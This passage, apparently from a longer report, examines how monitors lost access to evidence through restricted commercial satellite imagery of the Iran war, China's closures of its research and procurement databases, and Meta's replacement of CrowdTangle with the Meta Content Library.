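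Copernicus filled part of that gap. Reporters used its satellites to show the scale of Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, tankers probably loading off Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres nearby. These are all large, but Christoph Koettl, who works on visual investigations at the New York Times, told BBC Verify that he could not tell cars or other vehicles apart in the blurrier pictures. Columbro (2026), in *Se si spengono i satelliti*, cites the Economist journalist Joseph Clark on two things that only sharp commercial images can record, because at low resolution they are a few blurred pixels. One is the massacre at El Fasher in Sudan, where investigators needed to see people and traces of blood on the roads. The other is the size of crowds at aid distribution points in Gaza.

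Bellingcat used a tool that finds damage in Sentinel-1 radar data. A radar satellite sends pulses to the ground and records the echo, so it works at night and through cloud. When a building collapses, its echo changes, and a program can compare the echoes from before and after an attack across a whole city. But a changed echo doesn't show whether the building was a barracks or a clinic, or what weapon hit it. Investigators in Gaza had dealt with this by pairing radar data with sharp commercial images. Abdel-Ghani describes a tool from 2023 that combined European satellite data with American commercial images, and says the restrictions now hinder investigators who want to identify the buildings and the weapons.

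Airbus was the obvious replacement for sharp images, which it sells for a few hundred dollars each. New Lines Magazine bought some for an investigation into Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran, after its reporters had modelled the smoke plumes using weather satellites and social media footage. That price is affordable for a single story, but at $300 an image, checking 50 sites once a week for a month would cost $60,000. Airbus also lacks a daily archive like Planet's, so it may have no earlier image of a bombed site. It refuses to say whether it delays or blurs its images of the region, so buyers cannot tell whether an image is missing because no satellite passed or because someone withheld it.

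Investigators also turned to resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, and to images from China. The Economist (2026) reported in April that Chinese firms had flooded social media with pictures of the war, and called them "a warning as much as a rescue" for open-source analysts. One of these firms, MizarVision, had shown the American build-up at Middle Eastern bases in January, before the fighting began. A monitor who relies on such a company sees only what it decides to post and has no archive to search for what it left out.

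Unfamiliar sources are also easier to fake. Amir Farhand, founder of the Australian mapping platform Soar, told BBC Verify of "a massive spike in fake satellite imagery" during the conflict. In the summer, Google Earth introduced a tool that generated realistic satellite pictures, then withdrew it after criticism. Columbro writes that before the withdrawal, the open-source specialist Henk van Ess used the tool to make a picture of a bombed hospital in Gaza, and that it never refused a request. A trusted daily archive is the simplest way to expose such a picture, because anyone can look up the same place on the same day.

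### The targeting argument

Nobody in this dispute thinks an army at war should have to supply its enemy with fresh pictures of its own troops. Todd Harrison, a defence analyst and former US Air Force officer who argues for caution, told BBC Verify that Iran has limited satellites of its own and relies on Russia, China and whatever it can buy commercially. American and European companies have some of the best imaging systems in the world, and their pictures would help Iran decide where to strike and see afterwards whether the strike had worked.

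Space specialists told Reuters that Iran might obtain commercial images through other adversaries of the United States, and Planet said it feared "uncontrolled distribution". Planet sells a daily archive to traders, insurers and newspapers, and can't easily trace where each picture ends up. After six Americans died in Kuwait in the first days of the war, a short delay was a reasonable precaution, even without proof that any Planet image had reached Iran.

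In May, CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used imagery from any American vendor. This carries only modest weight, because intelligence agencies would be unlikely to publish such evidence. The stronger objection to the blackout is that Iran had other suppliers. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms, including MizarVision, for providing Iran with satellite imagery. One of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. In September, Middle East Monitor covered reports that pointed to China and Russia as suppliers, in *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 soldiers* (2026) and *Russian satellites likely gave Iran targeting edge against US assets* (2026). Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, says that when American firms stopped selling, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly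 offered pictures of the same places.

The restriction may still have been useful, since an army with two sources of images may gain from a third that photographs every base every day. But the other sources make the benefit smaller, while the harm to journalists and aid groups stays the same. The Washington Post's work also suggests a smaller benefit, since it began with more than a hundred pictures that Iran had obtained and published. "We now see what they have access to," Hill said.

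Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thinks the worry about targeting justifies only a delay. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told CJR. "I'm not sure that the indefinite hold does." He is right about mobile targets, since a ship or missile launcher will have moved after two weeks. A delay doesn't hide fixed sites such as hangars and radar stations, but Iran could already find those in prewar images, which Planet had not withdrawn.

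The best argument for holding images back for more than two weeks is the second use Harrison describes, checking the results of strikes. Iran may still be able to see from a three-week-old image that a radar is out of action and needs no second missile, or that engineers have repaired it. This argument has force for military bases, but much less for a school in Minab or a water plant in Gaza. Defenders of the wider blackout area could answer that Israeli troops count as allied personnel and operate in Gaza and southern Lebanon, but a two-week delay already protects troops on the move.

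Lair suspects that embarrassment had more to do with the indefinite hold, and Bill Greer, a former project manager at the company that became Vantor, agrees. Some circumstantial evidence supports them. Planet's first delay came four days after the Port Shuaiba pictures and within days of the reports on Minab, and the April withholding covered images that were nearly four weeks old. But American bases were also attacked that same week in March, and the restriction left images from the first days of the war available, including the pictures that had embarrassed Washington most. The government has never explained why a two-week delay was no longer enough. The Tshwane Principles would have required an authority to give that reason and allowed an independent body to review it.

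General Chance Saltzman, who heads the US Space Force, said in April that commercial imagery had become a fact of the battlefield, and that commanders should include it in their war games by asking what the enemy can see and how to respond. Harrison expects governments to make more requests like this one, but thinks they will become less effective as new suppliers appear.

### The customer that also regulates

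The request had no legal force, so Planet could have refused it, but it had commercial reasons to comply. According to *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, American defence and intelligence agencies supply as much as 59 per cent of some operators' revenue. Planet works for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the German and Swedish militaries and, through a subsidiary, the US Navy. The New York Times investigation also found blank areas far from Iran, over Edwards Air Force Base in California and in Cyprus, Crete, Djibouti and South Sudan.

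Greer calls what happened "voluntary compliance driven by commercial incentive structures, not legal mandates". Nobody has produced evidence that an official threatened a contract, and the company may have thought the request was justified. Either way, the newspapers and charities that lost the images had no order to challenge.

The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs fear that the plan would give the authorities more leverage over what these companies sell. If it works through purchase contracts, it could bind even companies whose licences no longer allow shutter control. That would be a considerable change from the 2020 rules. If the terms were published, monitors could at least see what a company had agreed to.

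Common Space, a non-profit that Greer co-founded, wants to build a satellite for humanitarian and journalistic use without depending financially on any government. To do so, it must find a country outside American control to license the satellite, devise safeguards against misuse, and raise the money to build and launch it.

Each of these is difficult. MethaneSAT, the Environmental Defense Fund's own satellite, lost contact after fifteen months. A single satellite can't reproduce Planet's daily record of the whole region, so Common Space would be best at photographing places that somebody had already asked about. Leaving American jurisdiction would put the satellite under another government's licence, and that government could still respond to American pressure. The EU's delay over the Gulf of Oman, for example, came after a request from Washington. The safeguards would also make Common Space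 a gatekeeper, because it would have to decide which aid groups or reporters to trust with a fresh image of a battlefield. Its main advantage over Planet is that it would have no defence contract to protect when making those decisions.

Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, told CJR that investigators increasingly need expensive commercial imagery to tell a story of harm and have powerful people believe it. A new satellite would ease the shortage of pictures, but witnesses in places that no satellite photographed would still struggle to be heard.

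## China's limits on foreign access to corporate, academic and procurement databases

Since 2022, Chinese data companies and government offices have closed some Chinese documents to readers abroad. Foreign analysts use such documents to learn what satellite images can't show, such as who supplied the software inside a Chinese naval base. The documents exist in great numbers because officials, companies and scholars in China need them.

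Analysts of Chinese technology rely on four main kinds of source. Company databases such as Qichacha and Tianyancha show who owns a firm. Wind, a Shanghai financial data service, provides economic figures such as home sales by city. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), an online library, holds an estimated 95 per cent of all academic writing in Chinese, along with government reports and statistical yearbooks, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. China's armed forces (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and state-owned defence companies post procurement notices, which invite bids and announce the winners.

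### From contract notices to evidence

*Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used procurement notices to find out what AI the Chinese military was buying.

1. They collected 66,207 procurement records published between 30 March and 1 December 2020.
2. They picked out the 21,086 that announced a contract award. Of these, 18,354 were public and gave details such as the buyer, the budget and the winner.
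3. They searched the names of the public contracts for 14 keywords, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "learning", and got 523 matches.
4. They checked the matches and threw out 180. "Learning", for example, had also turned up contracts for military education.

That left 343 AI contracts, or 1.9 per cent of the public awards. About a third were for autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. The contracts that listed a price averaged $240,000. The researchers identified 273 suppliers, most of them private companies founded after 2010, and only 8 per cent of the 273 appeared on American export-control or sanctions lists.

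CSET estimated that China's military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It reached this figure by applying the share of contracts that were for AI, 1.9 per cent, to an equipment budget of about $86 billion. The researchers call the estimate a minimum because the most expensive projects are probably secret. But the AI contracts were small, and if they were smaller than the average contract, the true figure for open purchases would be below $1.6 billion. The list of suppliers is firmer evidence than the spending estimate, since each name comes from a published award.

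### What closed, and when

Most of the closures were legally based on rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The rules took effect on 1 September 2022 and require a security review before a company sends "important" data, or large amounts of data, abroad.

| Service | Change for users abroad | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNKI | Lost theses, conference papers, patents, and legal and statistical databases | 1 April 2023 | CNKI's notice to subscribers, library announcements |
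| Wind | Lost details of companies' shareholders and ultimate owners, and home and land sales in some cities | From September 2022, wider later | Unnamed sources, some quoting Wind sales staff |
| Qichacha | Need a Chinese phone number to log in | From April 2023 | Users' reports and outside tests |
| Tianyancha | Need an internet address in mainland China | By mid-2023 | Users' reports |
| Procurement documents | Regulator told data providers to restrict access | March 2023 | Unnamed sources |

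The CNKI case is the best documented. CNKI told subscribers in its *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* that it was acting to comply with the data-transfer rules, and gave no date for resuming. The South China Morning Post reported that the notice went out on 17 March 2023, two weeks before the cut-off, to institutions such as Kyoto University and the Berlin State Library. Four groups of Chinese and East Asian studies librarians responded with *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (Council on East Asian Libraries, 2023). Although the companies had not written the rules, the librarians addressed the statement to CNKI, its parent company and its distributor.

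The only public account of Wind's restrictions on offshore access is a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (Zhu and Xie, 2023). One source had heard from a Wind salesperson that the regulator had told the company to stop supplying certain data to users abroad. Wind and the regulator did not comment, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the situation.

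The account of the company databases comes from The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) explains that asking for a Chinese phone number is an effective barrier because each number is linked to its holder's identity card. Aiqicha, another company database, has posted a notice that it "temporarily" does not support access from outside the mainland, in line with "relevant laws and regulations" that it doesn't name.

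Most of CNKI became available again. Theses and conference papers returned at the University of Hong Kong on 1 July 2023, according to the list in HKU Libraries' *Partial Suspension of CNKI Services*. The University of California regained access about nine months later, in March and April 2024, according to *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), an announcement from its digital library, CDL. The Hong Kong list still shows patents as suspended and seven databases as permanently discontinued, including one on national scientific achievements. Others cover agriculture and architecture, so military sensitivity can't explain all the closures. But *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024), a study by a former US defence analyst, reports that some journals related to national security also stayed closed.

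### Did American research prompt the closures?

In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the campaign to restrict databases began in earnest after American studies alarmed senior Chinese officials (key passages quoted in Schneider and Zhang 2023, *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*). The Journal's sources, unnamed people who had consulted with Chinese authorities, pointed to two CSET publications: a catalogue of Chinese programmes for recruiting scientists, and *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 brief on the Chinese military's access to American-designed chips, which also drew on procurement records. They also mentioned work by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. According to the same people, the March 2023 instruction covered company registrations, patents, journals and yearbooks as well as procurement documents.

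CSET confirmed only that it had received notice of changes to its CNKI access in March, "like many other organizations and university libraries". No Chinese official has said on the record that the studies were the cause.

The regulator opened a security review of CNKI in June 2022, the month *Silicon Twist* appeared. That timing fits the Journal's account, but it also fits other explanations. The Data Security Law behind the review dates from 2021, and CNKI was already under pressure within China. A library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had said in April 2022 that it would drop the service over its fees, and in May the market regulator began investigating CNKI as a suspected monopoly, according to China Daily's *Cybersecurity review on CNKI underway*.

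Official documents support the story better than the dates do. Brussee found a 2018 article on the website of China's state secrets agency that discussed foreign open-source intelligence at length, including Bellingcat's work. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to prevent state secrets from being leaked when published data is combined. Chinese authorities were therefore worried about this kind of research well before 2023, but that doesn't prove that any particular study prompted the restrictions.

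### Data security, privacy and public records

When the government opened the CNKI review, an official said it aimed to prevent risks to national data security and protect the public interest, according to *China launches cybersecurity review into online academic database* (2022) in the state newspaper Global Times. CNKI reportedly held large amounts of personal information and important data on defence, telecommunications, health and finance. In September 2023 the regulator fined the company about $6.9 million for mishandling personal data. It found that 14 of CNKI's apps had collected data illegally, some of it without users' consent, and that users could not delete their accounts, the South China Morning Post reported.

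Those look like real privacy failings, but they affect the apps' users, and shutting a library in Berlin out of a database of theses does nothing to fix them.

Critics of the closures can also answer that most of the material was already public, since scholars had published the articles and the army had posted the tenders for outsiders to read. Because users inside China kept their access, a foreign intelligence service could still get the documents through one helper there, so the closures mainly shut out people without such contacts, such as doctoral students abroad.

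Chinese officials' best argument for these limits is that harmless records can become sensitive when combined. *Harnessed Lightning*, for example, used public contracts for items that included toilet seats and ball bearings. No single notice revealed much, but together they identified 273 military suppliers, most of which the United States had not yet sanctioned. American policymakers use such work. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick of CSET published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, based on Chinese procurement documents, ahead of a House committee discussion of bills to tighten chip export controls.

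So the Chinese government can point to an identifiable harm. But the argument has no natural limit, because almost any record might matter in combination with others. The CNKI suspension covered theses on every subject and a database of traditional Chinese medicine. The argument also can't explain the removal of population data in Xinjiang, the region where a UN report found serious indications of crimes against humanity. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024) reports that after foreign researchers used local census data as evidence of abuses, at least three local governments took down their population reports and later put them back without the sensitive sections. Embarrassment explains that edit much better than protecting secrets or privacy does.

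### What analysts could still find

The closures did not stop research on procurement. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, CSET, 2025) draws on 2,857 AI-related award notices the military published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers classified the notices separately with a long keyword list and an OpenAI model, and a person decided wherever the two disagreed. The notices named 1,560 winners, 338 of which won at least two contracts when subsidiaries' wins are counted toward their parent companies. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership.

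The sample contains no classified contracts, and the report does not claim that it represents everything the military buys. It is also missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023. That period includes the month of the regulator's reported instruction, but a failed download could also have caused the gap. The report therefore compares only May to December of each year, when the count rose from 1,039 to 1,249. That is an increase of 20 per cent, although the report's text gives 16.

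The next study was harder for outsiders to check. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. In these documents the military describes what it wants before choosing a supplier. The requests covered tools to find American ships and submarines, systems to help commanders choose targets, and software to generate deepfakes. The study left out all references to individual notices because the documents had gone offline and the researchers considered them sensitive. They invited readers with questions to write to them. In 2021, by contrast, CSET had posted its raw contract data for anyone to download.

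Several other researchers told Radio Free Asia (2024) that they would not explain how they still got data out of China, because publicity could get the route closed. One called it "a game of cat and mouse". Their caution makes sense, but it means other scholars can't repeat the work.

Researchers are still finding newer records. C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese contracts dated as late as 15 January 2026 in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). More than 540 of the records named a specific chip model.

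Procurement records have limits even when nobody has removed any. The Wire China describes a $354,000 building contract for a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing that included four Nvidia workstations. A search by contract name, like the one CSET ran in 2021, would probably have missed it. The records also don't show whether restricted goods ever arrived.

### When the sensitive notices go first

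The number of contracts an analyst can see depends on how many the military signs and what share it publishes, so a fall in the count may mean less buying or less publishing. If officials withhold the sensitive notices first, the published notices also give a false picture of what the military wants.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine AI purchases | 800 | 800 |
| Sensitive AI purchases | 200 | 400 |
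| Routine notices published (90 per cent both years) | 720 | 720 |
| Sensitive notices published (50, then 10 per cent) | 100 | 40 |
| Notices an analyst can see | 820 | 760 |

Purchases rose by 20 per cent, but the analyst sees a 7 per cent fall. Sensitive purchases doubled, but their share of the visible notices fell from 12 to 5 per cent.

Chinese courts published 63 per cent fewer judgments in 2022 than in 2020, although prosecutions rose by 12 per cent between 2017 and 2022, Brussee and von Carnap report. Cases involving well-connected people or the death penalty are among those most often missing. Anyone using the published judgments to measure crime would wrongly conclude that it had collapsed.

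Public procurement records were already incomplete before the closures. CSET's 2020 records included notices marked confidential or secret, which gave little detail. About one in eight contract awards were marked this way, compared with more than half of the notices in which a unit stated a requirement. Secrecy may also skew the 2025 findings. The army advertises openly to reach companies it hasn't worked with before, so a sample of open notices probably contains too many newcomers and too few of the old state arms makers.

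A drop in published procurement notices can mean that the government is buying less or publishing less, and there are ways to tell which. China's State Council numbers its policy documents, so gaps in the numbering show that some were not published. Brussee and von Carnap used these gaps to estimate that the share it published fell from 88 per cent in 2015 to 68 per cent in 2022. Analysts could do the same for procurement notices that carry consecutive numbers. They can also save each notice as it appears and check later which ones have disappeared. A dead link alone is weak evidence that a document was withdrawn. Of 3,863 links to official documents from 2021, 22 per cent had failed by July 2023, mostly because a website had changed or was down. The document was missing from a site that still worked normally in only 2 per cent of cases.

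### The position in 2026

Many Chinese government websites are also hard to open from abroad. In November 2025 Brussee tried to open all 13,508 of them from 14 countries and territories. From Shanghai 91 per cent loaded, from Hong Kong 66 per cent, and from most other places fewer than half. Only about 10 per cent were deliberately blocking foreign visitors, including those of the Supreme People's Court and Anhui province. Most of the other failures were timeouts, probably caused by poor connections into China. Brussee found no sign of a central plan. Blocking foreigners is the safer choice for local officials, because they can fail an inspection if their site leaks secrets or causes a scandal, while nobody checks whether it loads abroad.

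Access to military sources has narrowed further. Rules issued in February 2025 ban publishing undisclosed military information online. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, writes that the leading journal *China Military Science* appears to have stopped public access, and that the air force and navy newspapers closed to outsiders several years ago. The main textbook on how the PLA would fight a campaign dates from 2006. When Morris played the Chinese side in American war games, he saw teammates choose early nuclear strikes or attacks on civilians, which contradict the Chinese doctrine he has read. He expects the US government to keep assuming the worst where it lacks information.

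Procurement notices are likely to remain the most open of these sources, because the army can't attract new suppliers without telling them what it wants to buy. But a notice only has to stay online until the bids are in, so monitors who want a lasting record need to copy each notice while it is up.

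## Meta's shutdown of CrowdTangle

Journalists who followed Facebook lost their main source on 14 August 2024, when Facebook's owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, holds more data but is open to far fewer people. Most newsrooms can't use it because they are for-profit businesses.

### What CrowdTangle did

CrowdTangle let users search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and chart the growth of particular pages and groups. A page represents an organisation or a well-known person, such as a newspaper or a senator. For each post, it showed engagement, the total of reactions (such as likes), comments and shares. It mainly followed large pages, public groups and prominent accounts, and had no access to private profiles or closed groups. It also gave no demographic details of the people who read a post, which *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on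 Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) describes as a major limitation.

Suppose a website falsely claims that a town's tap water is poisoned. A reporter could trace the story in five steps (the figures are invented).

1. She enters the story's web address, and CrowdTangle lists the public posts that link to it.
2. She sorts them by time. The first appeared at 8.02 in the morning on a page with 3,000 followers.
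3. She sorts them by engagement. Of 55,000 interactions in all, 40,000 belong to a radio host's post from that evening, so the story took off only after he shared it.
4. She looks for pages that posted the link within seconds of one another, which may mean that one person runs them all.
5. She contacts the radio host and the owner of the first page.

The first public post may not be the origin, because the rumour could have started in a private group or on another service. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, automated the fourth step. His program looked for coordinated link sharing and sent its findings to a spreadsheet for fact-checkers three times a day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024).

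CrowdTangle was free, and tens of thousands of people had access. Some researchers had to apply, since Meta's closure notice addresses those with pending applications, although Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes as Meta sets a date* (2024) says that users did not. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) describes the tool as integral to the newsroom's series on pandemic misinformation. A Google Scholar search for CrowdTangle returned 2,740 papers.

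### From promotion to closure

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in 2011, originally to help organisers and advocates, according to Tech Policy Press' *Independent Researchers and Journalists Mourn the Loss of CrowdTangle*. It soon became a service for publishers. Facebook bought it in 2016, when news sites relied heavily on traffic from Facebook, and made it free. Facebook staff trained academics and newsrooms to use it, and during the 2020 election the company gave election boards in every US state access to it.

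The trouble began that same year, when Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, set up an automated Twitter account with Giglietto's help. Every day it listed the ten link posts by US pages with the most engagement. On 14 July 2021, according to Gizmodo, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro had four of the ten. Sean Hannity, Newsmax and Dan Bongino, all on the American right, were also listed, along with a small Massachusetts newspaper and the rapper Nelly. Roose wrote that Facebook executives feared people would blame them for a second Trump victory.

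Executives objected that the list measured the wrong thing, and that ranking posts by reach, the number of people who see them, would give a fairer picture. But false and misleading stories also rose to the top of the reach lists. "Reach leaderboard isn't a total win from a comms point of view," Silverman wrote in a message quoted by Nieman Lab.

In April 2021 Silverman told his staff on a video call that Facebook was splitting them up. According to The New York Times' *Inside Facebook’s Data Wars*, Facebook moved CrowdTangle under the team that fights misinformation, reassigned some employees and took day-to-day management away from Silverman. Facebook said it was simply combining CrowdTangle with its other transparency work, while current and former employees said the tool was making the company look bad, SFist (2021) reported. Facebook renamed itself Meta later that year. The company stopped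 admitting new users and investing in the tool, which became less reliable, according to Axios' *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024).

Meta announced on 14 March 2024 that it would close CrowdTangle. Users had five months to finish projects and download past data, which was generous compared with Planet's retroactive withdrawal of satellite images. But Meta did not transfer users to the new tool, and Ulrike Klinger, a professor of digital democracy, told Nieman Lab that Meta's emails gave no guidance on what to do next.

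More than 170 people and organisations, including Silverman, signed an open letter asking Meta to keep CrowdTangle running until January 2025, after the US presidential election. Members of Congress from both parties also appealed to Meta. Meta added live dashboards for each EU country after the European Commission opened formal proceedings against it, but kept to its planned shutdown date.

### Engagement and reach

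Meta's complaint about engagement has substance, as two invented posts show.

| Post | People who saw it | Share who reacted, commented or shared | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a political column | 200,000 | 5 per cent | 10,000 |
| Recipe video | 2,000,000 | 0.2 per cent | 4,000 |

A list ranked by engagement puts the column first, although ten times as many people saw the recipe. Roose's list therefore did not show what Americans typically saw on Facebook. It also covered only links posted by pages, so it left out photographs, videos and everything that users' friends posted. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that CrowdTangle measured only "a narrow cake slice of a cake slice".

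Engagement is still a good measure for other purposes. Timestamps and share counts are good enough for the reporter with the poisoned-water story to find out who posted it first and whose post made it spread. Comparisons within one page are also fairly safe. If a politician's posts suddenly draw five times their usual engagement, something has changed, even if the exact size of the audience is unknown.

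Until the Library arrived, only Meta had the figures that could settle the argument. In 2021 it began publishing reports on its most widely viewed content, which suggested that spam was often more prevalent than politics. Researchers raised significant questions about how Meta reached that conclusion, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*.

The Library shows how many views a post received, which CrowdTangle never could. Meta's *Frequently asked questions* defines views as the number of times a post was on screen, including repeat appearances to the same account, and a quarter of a second is enough to count. Views are therefore not the same as reach. If ten people each scroll past a post five times, it has 50 views and a reach of ten. According to Meta's documentation, the Library shows no view count for posts with fewer than 100 views, for Facebook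 posts from before 2017 or for Instagram posts from before October 2022. A Meta spokesperson had justified the closure partly by saying that CrowdTangle "was not designed to measure 'reach'". Strictly speaking, the Library doesn't measure reach either, though views come much closer.

### Meta's reasons

Meta said in its closure notice that ending CrowdTangle would let it focus on the Meta Content Library, which it had designed to meet new legal duties and its own privacy and security standards.

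Clegg also called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool". It had degraded because Meta had broken up its team and stopped spending on it. The tool was already in maintenance mode, so the extra months critics asked for would have cost Meta little. He said too that it had been built for "a wholly different purpose" from research. Alice Marwick of the University of North Carolina called this a "retcon", a rewriting of history, because Facebook staff had trained her and her colleagues to use it.

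The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, and Meta reportedly kept CrowdTangle open until it felt the Meta Content Library could meet that duty. This explains why Meta built the Library, but not why it shut out commercial newsrooms, since a duty to admit researchers doesn't stop a company from admitting reporters too.

Privacy was a weak reason to close CrowdTangle, which showed only public posts, mostly from large or prominent accounts. Meta suggested that newsrooms use paid services such as NewsWhip and Meltwater, which also track social media. The privacy argument is stronger for the newer data in the Meta Content Library, such as comments by ordinary people and posts from profiles with a few hundred followers. Meta could have kept that material in a secure environment and left data on large pages open to everyone, as before.

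Critics believe that Meta closed the tool because its results were embarrassing. Silverman's message is unusually direct evidence that public relations affected the choice of measure in 2021. Gogarty and Webb (2021), writing for the campaign group Media Matters, also quote a former executive, who said people liked the transparency until it "created press cycles Facebook didn't like". The evidence about the 2024 decision is weaker. By then Meta was moving away from news and politics, and a tool built for publishers no longer served its business. Embarrassment probably explains why Meta broke up and neglected CrowdTangle, and after three years of neglect it may have needed no further motive to close it. But it still looks suspicious that Meta excluded commercial newsrooms from the replacement, because they had published many of the unflattering stories. If Meta was worried that businesses would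 exploit the data, it could have offered newsrooms a licence limited to journalism.

### CrowdTangle and the Content Library compared

In mid-2024 Proof News, a non-profit newsroom, worked with the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute to compare CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library on eleven topics. They found that the Library had fewer features and was harder to get access to. Meta has since fixed some of these shortcomings.

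| | CrowdTangle | Library, mid-2024 | Library, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Newsrooms, academics, campaigners, election officials | Academics, non-profit researchers, Meta's fact-checking partners | Academics and non-profit research bodies |
| Approval | Usually none needed | Over a month for some API applicants | Four to six weeks, by Meta's estimate |
| Search | Keywords, and the performance of a custom list of accounts | Keywords, with no way to track how a custom list performs | Keywords, lists of up to 1,000 accounts, custom dashboards |
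| Export | Automatic exports allowed | Restricted | Spreadsheets for large or verified accounts only |
| Coverage | Mainly large or prominent public accounts | All public pages and groups, and profiles with many followers | Also profiles with 100 followers, Threads, Marketplace and WhatsApp channels |
| Views | No | Yes | Yes |
| Text of comments | No | Yes | Yes |

The export limits made some projects unworkable. Giglietto could no longer send results to fact-checkers automatically, and he said Roose's daily list would be impossible with the new tool. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a Canadian project that followed politicians and news outlets across several platforms. The project's Facebook data ends on 14 August 2024 because the Library's secure environment was incompatible with the software the researchers had built. They kept following Instagram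 by scraping, which they found more fragile.

Some of the Library's extra data is a clear improvement. Lena Frischlich of the University of Southern Denmark, who tested an early version, credited Meta's developers with listening to researchers, who had asked for access to users' comments, among other things. She also pointed out that a humanities scholar might have to hire a data scientist to use the API, whereas CrowdTangle required no programming.

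The reporter with the poisoned-water story would have a harder time in the Library even if Meta let her in. The web tool retrieves only the top 1,000 results of a search. It can't look up a Facebook post by its address, so it is difficult to follow up when a reader sends a link to one. Meta lists the address of a shared web page among the searchable items in its documentation, but says further down that the index doesn't search for full address matches. New accounts may take up to four days to appear, which is a serious gap because people who spread false stories often create accounts for the purpose.

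### Three applicants

Meta's *Get access* requires academic institutions to be accredited, non-profit, able to grant degrees, and dedicated to education and research. Any other organization must be a non-profit whose primary purpose or core activity is scientific or public interest research. Applicants and their institutions must also be outside any jurisdiction under US, UK, EU or UN sanctions.

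A local newspaper may want to find out who is spreading rumours about a school board election. If it is run for profit, it fails both tests for access, because it is a business and grants no degrees, even if its reporting serves the public. Meta's closure notice refers such applicants to the statistics in Meta Business Suite, its tool for companies that use its platforms, and to outside vendors. The newspaper could ask a university to run the searches, but a reporter who wanted to log in as the university's collaborator would probably be rejected, because the reviewers also check each collaborator's organisation.

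A professor at a public university leading a team with two doctoral students, for example, is eligible for access to Meta's data. She describes her research and the data she needs, and says whether the work will help to identify "systemic risks", EU law's term for large-scale harms, in the EU. France's Secure Data Access Center (CASD) took over the reviews in December 2025. It decides in two to three weeks, and Meta then takes another two to three to process the application. CASD's *New project with Meta* says the change was meant to speed up the process, but the total is the same four to six weeks that Meta quoted in 2024, when the University of Michigan reviewed applications. The reviewers look at the students' applications only after approving the professor's. If the second round takes as long as the first, the students can start work 8 to 12 weeks after she applied. Access lasts two years.

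The third applicant is a charity in Ghana with six staff, which teaches media literacy and records hate speech before elections. It is a non-profit, and Ghana is not under sanctions, so the decision depends on whether the reviewers accept research as one of its core activities. It has a good case if it publishes regular monitoring reports, but may not if it mostly runs workshops. It must apply in English, and according to Meta's guide, an application still incomplete after two requests for more information will be rejected. The guide mentions no appeal. The charity would probably be admitted, but without a programmer it could use only the web tool. A similar charity in neighbouring Togo could be admitted and still find almost nothing about its own country, because the Library excludes public content from Togo, China, North Korea and South Korea.

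Non-profit newsrooms can try the second route, but one of them, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, concluded in 2024 that the rules made the Library "virtually useless to journalists".

Early figures on approvals are discouraging, though they come from a small survey. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports that 32 of the 36 respondents to a May 2024 survey expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied to the Meta Content Library, and four of them had been given access. Some of the other seven may have been waiting for an answer, and people angry about the closure were more likely to respond to the survey. The Library reportedly had several hundred users when CrowdTangle closed.

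### How the Library performs

The most careful test so far compares the Library with what Instagram showed a user. Bekavac and Mayer invented an Instagram user interested in politics and saved every post that Instagram recommended in its Explore feed from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. When they searched for the same posts through the Library's API between March and June 2025, they could retrieve about half. They had to match the posts by content because the Library replaces Instagram's post IDs with its own.

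The main cause seems to be the minimum number of followers an account must have for its posts to be included. Bekavac and Mayer calculated the share of posts that each of Meta's successive minimums would exclude.

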